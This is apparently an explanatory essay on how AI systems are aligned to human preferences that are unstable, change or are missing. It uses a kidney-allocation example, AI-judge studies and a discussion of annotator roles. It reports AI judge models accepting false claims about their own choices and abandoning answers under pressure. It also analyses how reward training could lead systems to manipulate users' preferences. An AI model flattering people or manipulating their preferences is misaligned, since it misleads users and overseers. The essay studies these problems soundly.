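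Whether giving reasons makes choices better is less clear, because Timothy Wilson found that people's attitudes predicted their behaviour less well once they had explained those attitudes. Someone may prefer a reply for its warmth but mention its length because length is easier to defend. If she has to write her reasons before choosing, she may choose the reply that fits them.

A form can also shape the reasons annotators give. The HelpSteer3 instructions set a length of 10 to 50 words for each explanation, discourage phrases such as "I think that", and require an opening sentence that names the better response. These rules make the explanations easier to compare, but they also encourage annotators to present personal taste as a fact about the text.

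Asking for reasons is most useful in a small trial, where a developer can use the answers to find and fix confusing instructions. If she wants reasons for every comparison, she could first ask a random half of annotators for them and check whether that half repeats its choices more often than the other half when shown the same comparisons again.

### Using AI judges instead

An AI judge doesn't get tired, so a developer can ask it the same question a thousand times. Wu tested whether fifteen language models' choices were stable. Each model compared 200 pairs of replies and gave reasons for its choices. Wu then calmly told the model that it had chosen the reply it had rejected, and asked why that reply was better.

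Nine of the models accepted the false statement at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six accepted it 4 to 33 percent of the time. This test was easier than the one Wu gave people, because each model's original answer was still in the conversation. When Wu had the models first give a choice without reasons, four of the fifteen became significantly more likely to accept the false statement. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent.

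Wu also told the models their actual choices and pressed them to change their answers. Among the thirteen models with valid results, the median model did so 91.4 percent of the time. A developer can avoid this problem by asking for each judgement in a new conversation and not arguing with the answer. The models were older or smaller than the best ones available in late 2026, so newer judge models may change their answers less often.

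An AI judge can give stable answers and still be wrong about people. A program that always picks the longer reply never contradicts itself, whichever reply people prefer. Calling most comparisons a tie can also make answers stable. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), people called 14 to 18 percent of comparisons between arguments a tie, depending on the quality they were judging. One small model, Mistral-7B, did so up to 92 percent of the time. If it did that in two separate runs, its answers would match in at least 84 percent of comparisons, even though each run would pick a better argument in only 8 percent.

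Other judges rarely declare a tie. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compared GPT-4.1 with a method that scores replies by the pieces of information they contain. GPT-4.1 agreed with people more often when they had picked a clear winner. But it declared ties in only 4.25 percent of single-question comparisons, and it chose the opposite reply from people 1,102 times, compared with 817 for the other method. A judge that nearly always picks a winner will sometimes pick one when people had no preference.

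AI judges can also favour replies that people don't. With ordinary instructions, the 87 people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* preferred the reply that drew on their personal information 38.7 percent of the time and the other reply 41.9 percent. AI judges chose the personalised reply much more often, even though the judges had the same personal information. When people clearly preferred one reply, a standard AI judge predicted their choice correctly 59.6 percent of the time, little better than always guessing the more popular kind of reply.

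A small model trained on these human judgements was right 72.8 percent of the time for people it had not seen. It also used an AI model, but only to score features of the replies, such as whether they made unwarranted assumptions about the user. People's choices determined how much each feature counted. AI judges can therefore reduce the number of human answers developers need, but developers still have to ask people to find out whether the judge agrees with them.

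## What should an AI system follow when preferences change or are missing?

Suppose a hospital wants an AI tool to help decide who gets a kidney, and asks a doctor to choose between two patients. She picks patient A on Monday and patient B on Thursday. People in the kidney studies sometimes changed their answers like this when the patients were closely matched. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier answer, the later one, their average or neither. Other researchers would prefer that it follow the answer she would give after reflection.

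| What the tool follows | What this assumes | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's answer | Thursday's was a slip | She may have changed her mind for good reasons |
| Thursday's answer | She has learned or reconsidered something | She may have been tired, or someone may have manipulated her |
| The average | Both answers are noisy readings of one preference | One answer each way is a tie, so it doesn't pick a patient |
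| Her answer after reflection | Reflection leads to one answer, and someone can predict it | The answer may depend on how she reflects |
| Neither | Her answers don't reveal a preference | Someone still has to choose a patient |

How much Thursday's answer should count depends on how often people slip and how often they really change their minds. Suppose the doctor slips 15 percent of the time, and there is a 5 percent chance that her preference changed between the two days. If nothing else favours either patient, the probability that she now prefers B is about 56 percent. If the chance of a change is 30 percent instead, that probability rises to 76 percent. A developer can't determine from two answers which of these rates is right, and the calculation assumes that she had a preference on both days.

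Averaging a person's answers becomes more practical when there are many of them, but someone has to decide how much each period of her life should count. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that averaging treats her as a series of separate moments and ignores what makes her one person.

Researchers who build personal assistants often treat the latest preference as the correct one. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates users whose preferences change after life events. One user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, and then wants direct answers but never says so. Given five possible replies, the best of 25 AI models chose the one that fitted the user's current preference 52.8 percent of the time. All 25 chose the reply that fitted the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors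 had been spread evenly across the wrong replies.

These questions have correct answers because the researchers assigned each simulated user a current preference. A real chief executive might still enjoy Socratic discussion, or might not have thought about it. Li and colleagues also asked 160 real people to rate six relevant preferences before a planned event and again about two weeks later. After 17.5 percent of the events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The count doesn't separate these shifts by cause, so some may reflect inconsistent answers rather than lasting change.

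### Correcting the preference first

One approach is to follow the preferences people would have without their mistakes. This works best for factual errors. If the doctor chose B because she misread three years on the waiting list as five, someone can show her the right figure and ask again.

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took the idea much further with "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposed goal for superintelligent AI. According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), he reasoned that people's current wishes are probably confused and inconsistent, so the AI should work out what humanity would want if people were wiser, knew more and had longer to deliberate.

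However, that question may have no single answer. Suppose the doctor first reads about how many years of life a transplant adds and decides that this matters most. When she later reads that patients with children should have priority, she rejects this as unfair to the childless. If she had read about children first, she might have made family needs her principle and rejected extra years as unfair to the old. In both cases she knows the same facts and has thought carefully. Question order can change people's survey answers, so reading order could plausibly change her principles too, although longer reflection might reduce the effect.

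*On the limits of idealized values* identifies indeterminacy and circularity, among other problems, in the view that people should value what an idealised version of them would value. The doctor's two conclusions illustrate indeterminacy. The circularity appears when she tries to decide which route was better, because she has to rely on values that reflection was supposed to settle. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) raises a similar objection about whole societies, which have no single way of reasoning that everyone accepts. We could let people choose how to resolve their own conflicts, but *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that these meta-preferences are values too, and people will disagree about them.

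Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept corrected preferences as a partial solution when people's preferences change because they learn facts or think harder. They see a deeper problem when someone's values change without her becoming better informed. She may take up an art form so that she will come to appreciate it, or lower her expectations to suit an oppressive home. An AI system can't choose between her earlier and later values in either case by asking which version of her knows more.

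*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which would apply regardless of people's extrapolated wishes. Developers can already check accuracy against facts, whereas nobody can check what humanity would want after ideal reflection. The standard would also rule out deceiving people on the grounds that their wiser selves would approve. But the standard doesn't help the doctor choose, since she can be accurate and honest about both patients.

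### When a system can change what people want

So far, the doctor's preferences have changed without any influence from the tool. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when an AI system can cause the change. In its opening example, Alice tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, but later asks it for fast food. An assistant rewarded in training for her future satisfaction may have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her earlier self.

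A second example has numbers. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but will come to like them if a recommender system shows him one. His original self gives each showing −100, and his converted self gives each one +100. Suppose that leaving him alone scores zero. The system's total depends on whose judgement counts:

| Showings | Scored by Bob's original preferences | Scored by his preferences at the time | Scored by his final preferences |
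|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | −200 | 0 | +200 |
| 3 | −300 | +100 | +300 |
| 10 | −1,000 | +800 | +1,000 |

If the system is scored on what Bob thinks at each moment, converting him gives a higher total score from the third showing onward. If only his final opinion counts, converting him gives a higher score immediately. Training can favour whatever behaviour scores higher, so the system could learn to manipulate him without having that as a goal.

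Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks resemble the third column, while RLHF resembles the last column because annotators judge a reply after it may have flattered or persuaded them. These comparisons simplify a lot, and an annotator who has read one flattering reply has changed much less than Bob.

Using only a person's original preferences has other drawbacks. A therapy chatbot trained on what a user wants today could encourage unhealthy habits of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

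Having the system plan over a shorter period can help, since converting Bob brings no net gain within two showings. But clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust only later, so a short-sighted system will use it and a more far-sighted one might not. Harmful influence and good teaching can also produce the same numbers. If we replace Bob with a pupil who hates algebra until a tutor gets him to enjoy it, the table stays the same, but most people would welcome the change.

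Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets and find a weakness in each. The most cautious allows the system to act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as doing nothing. Under that rule, the system would do nothing in Bob's case. But doing nothing is hardly neutral for the kidney tool, because both patients could lose the chance of a transplant.

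Their examples prove that a scoring rule can reward manipulation, but they don't show that deployed systems often manipulate people. The designer in these examples is assumed to know all of a person's preferences and how they will change, though, so choosing a target would still be difficult with perfect data.

In practice, a company mostly sees behaviour, which makes influence harder to notice. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analysed 1,554 records of users' engagement with particular categories of content. Users kept coming back in 77 percent of the records, lost interest over time in 13 percent, and showed only a brief burst of interest in 1 percent. The paper treats repeated engagement as usually safe evidence of a long-term preference. But Bob would also keep coming back, and his record would not show that the recommender had created his interest.

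### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards suited to their roles instead of treating preferences as the target. They think the people affected should negotiate these standards. The hospital's tool would follow agreed rules for allocating kidneys, and the doctor's change of mind would matter only if it gave the hospital a reason to revise those rules.

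A negotiated standard can differ from the result of a poll. For example, if developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories, most may say yes. The standard could still give copyright holders a veto, because users' enjoyment doesn't settle whether copying is acceptable.

The proposed standard for a general assistant is the ideal of a good assistant, one that admits uncertainty about what the user wants, respects her values even when a passing request conflicts with them, and avoids harming others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think RLHF already works partly in this way. An annotator who picks the less harmful reply is usually applying a standard of harmlessness rather than choosing the reply she would enjoy.

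Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that developers would still use human judgements as the data for learning these standards. Those judgements may be unstable, but some errors are easier to find when the system is learning standards rather than preferences. If an annotator changes her mind about whether a reply gives away a patient's name, the developer can check the reply against the privacy rule. There may be nothing comparable to check if she changes her mind about which poem about goldfish she likes.

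This advantage disappears when a rule doesn't settle the case. Under the rule "Treat patients fairly," the doctor still has to choose between A and B, and may interpret fairness differently on Monday and Thursday.

People may also fail to agree on a rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems could then follow norms that people would hypothetically agree on, but this brings back the problem with idealised preferences, because the result may depend on how we imagine the negotiation. Their more practical suggestion is that people who disagree can each use their own version of a system if it has little effect on outsiders. For example, two users can have assistants with different tastes in poetry. This wouldn't work for deciding who gets a donated kidney, because only one patient can receive it.

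Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think a reward model learned from people's preferences is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people know roughly how to trade price against quality.

### Governing how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that people's preferences form partly through using technology, so AI systems can't avoid influencing them. They cite an experiment before the 2018 US election in which people who lost access to Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. The experiment is good evidence that using a platform can affect people's views, but it doesn't show which feature was responsible.

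They propose that a system should pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five constraints:

- Her immediate wants, goals, identity and values should not come into growing conflict.
- She should endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
- The system should not shift her preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- It should not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
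- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Bob's case shows why one constraint would not be enough. Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement by a person's preferences at the end of the period, so Bob would approve of his own conversion. The constraint on factual beliefs would forbid the conversion if the conspiracy theories were false. If a system gradually made him prefer short videos to books, he might not believe anything false, and only the limit on influence would clearly apply.

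Kanwal and Tran measure influence by comparing a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, such as no intervention. They add up the gap at every time step and cap the total. If a tutor leaves a pupil liking maths one point more than he otherwise would, the gap counts again every week, so even this small and welcome change will eventually exceed any fixed limit. The measure also compares averages, so if a system were equally likely to push someone one point to the left or one point to the right politically, the two effects would cancel out and the measure would show no influence.

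Kanwal and Tran call their mathematics a sketch and acknowledge that the baseline and the limits are moral choices. For teaching, they suggest comparing the system with a human tutor, which would solve the pupil's case if the tutor would have had the same effect. They also concede that no intervention is a poor baseline for someone with an addiction, who may need help to change.

The proposal is useful even if the doctor had no preference before the hospital asked her. The hospital could check whether its tool's charts exaggerate one patient's prospects, or whether the tool's recommendations have gradually made her care less about waiting time. But she can form her preferences through a fair process and still be undecided between A and B.

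### What annotators' answers are for

Whether the doctor's inconsistency matters also depends on why the hospital asked her. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three purposes that annotators can serve. They can extend the developer's own judgement to new cases, provide evidence, or exercise authority over what the system does. The evidence can concern either a fact or a community's views. The last column below extends this account to changed answers:

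| Purpose | Example question | If an annotator changes her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgement | Which reply fits company policy? | The developer can say which answer is right |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this dose correct? | One answer is wrong, and a reference book may show which |
| Evidence about a community's views | Would most people find this joke offensive? | Her answer is a weaker guide, and asking more people may help |
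| Authority to decide | Should the system be allowed to write this? | The rules of the vote determine which answer counts |

Someone with authority can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. An election result stands even if some voters would choose differently a week later, because a vote is a decision, whether or not it reflects a lasting preference.

The result of a close vote may still change if the vote is repeated. If a panel of 101 people votes 53 to 48 for a rule, and each person would independently repeat their vote 85 percent of the time, a second vote would reverse the result about 30 percent of the time. If the first vote were 60 to 41, that would fall to about 3 percent. Either result can be binding if everyone agreed in advance that the first vote would be final. But if the developer can repeat the vote until she likes the result, or choose wording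 that changes it, she has kept most of the power.

Coyne doesn't think a lone annotator has this kind of authority. A group could have it if its members were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agreed to be bound by their decision. Ordinary paid annotation rarely meets these conditions.

The purpose also determines whether a developer should remove annotators. OpenAI's researchers said in 2022 that they were aligning the language model InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they favoured annotators who agreed with them at least 75 percent of the time. That makes sense if the annotators stand in for the researchers. On a panel that represents the public, the same test would exclude people for disagreeing with the company. Removing people from such a panel for inconsistency could be just as wrong, since voters don't lose their vote when they change their minds.

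When instructions are vague, annotators may answer with different purposes in mind. If a developer asks only whether a reply is harmful, one annotator may follow company policy, another may give her own view and a third may guess what most people think. One person could also switch between these approaches from day to day, and her answers would then change even if the policy, her view and her guess all stayed the same.

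Coyne recommends separate procedures for different kinds of question. A company could decide its chatbot's tone itself, ask experts about medical doses, survey the public about offensive language, and let a representative panel decide when the chatbot should decline to discuss political controversies. The results can conflict, for instance when an accurate answer is also offensive. Coyne acknowledges this and suggests again asking which of the three purposes should govern how to resolve the conflict.

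### When there is no preference to follow

If a person has no preference, an AI system can leave the choice open, ask her or follow a rule.

Leaving a choice open is different from scoring the options as equal. Suppose a student has no preference between medicine and law, and a reward model gives medicine 0.51 and law 0.50 because of noise in its training data. A system that always pursues the higher score would steer her, and every other undecided student it advised, towards medicine. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant should recognise that some options can't be ranked. It should help her understand both careers without presenting either as better.

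Asking makes sense when the answer matters to the user and she can give one. The assistant in *MAESTRO* (2026), which books cinema tickets, is instructed to act when the user's intention is clear. If a stated preference points to one option, it suggests that option and waits for her to confirm. If several options remain and nothing she has said separates them, it asks. For example, a user who says she prefers evenings may get a suggestion for the 8 p.m. showing, but the assistant won't book it until she agrees.

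An AI system's question can lead someone to form a preference she didn't have before. That may be fine for choosing a cinema seat, since she only needs a decision for tonight. It becomes a problem if the system stores her answer as a lasting fact about her and uses it to make more important choices. The system could record when and how it asked, and ask again before relying on the answer for a different choice.

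Some choices can't wait for a settled preference. If a kidney becomes available while the doctor is still undecided, the hospital could use a published rule, such as giving it to whoever has waited longest or holding a lottery among patients with equal medical claims. People can challenge the rule and change it for future cases. The hospital should not have the tool break the tie and then present the result as what the doctor really wanted.
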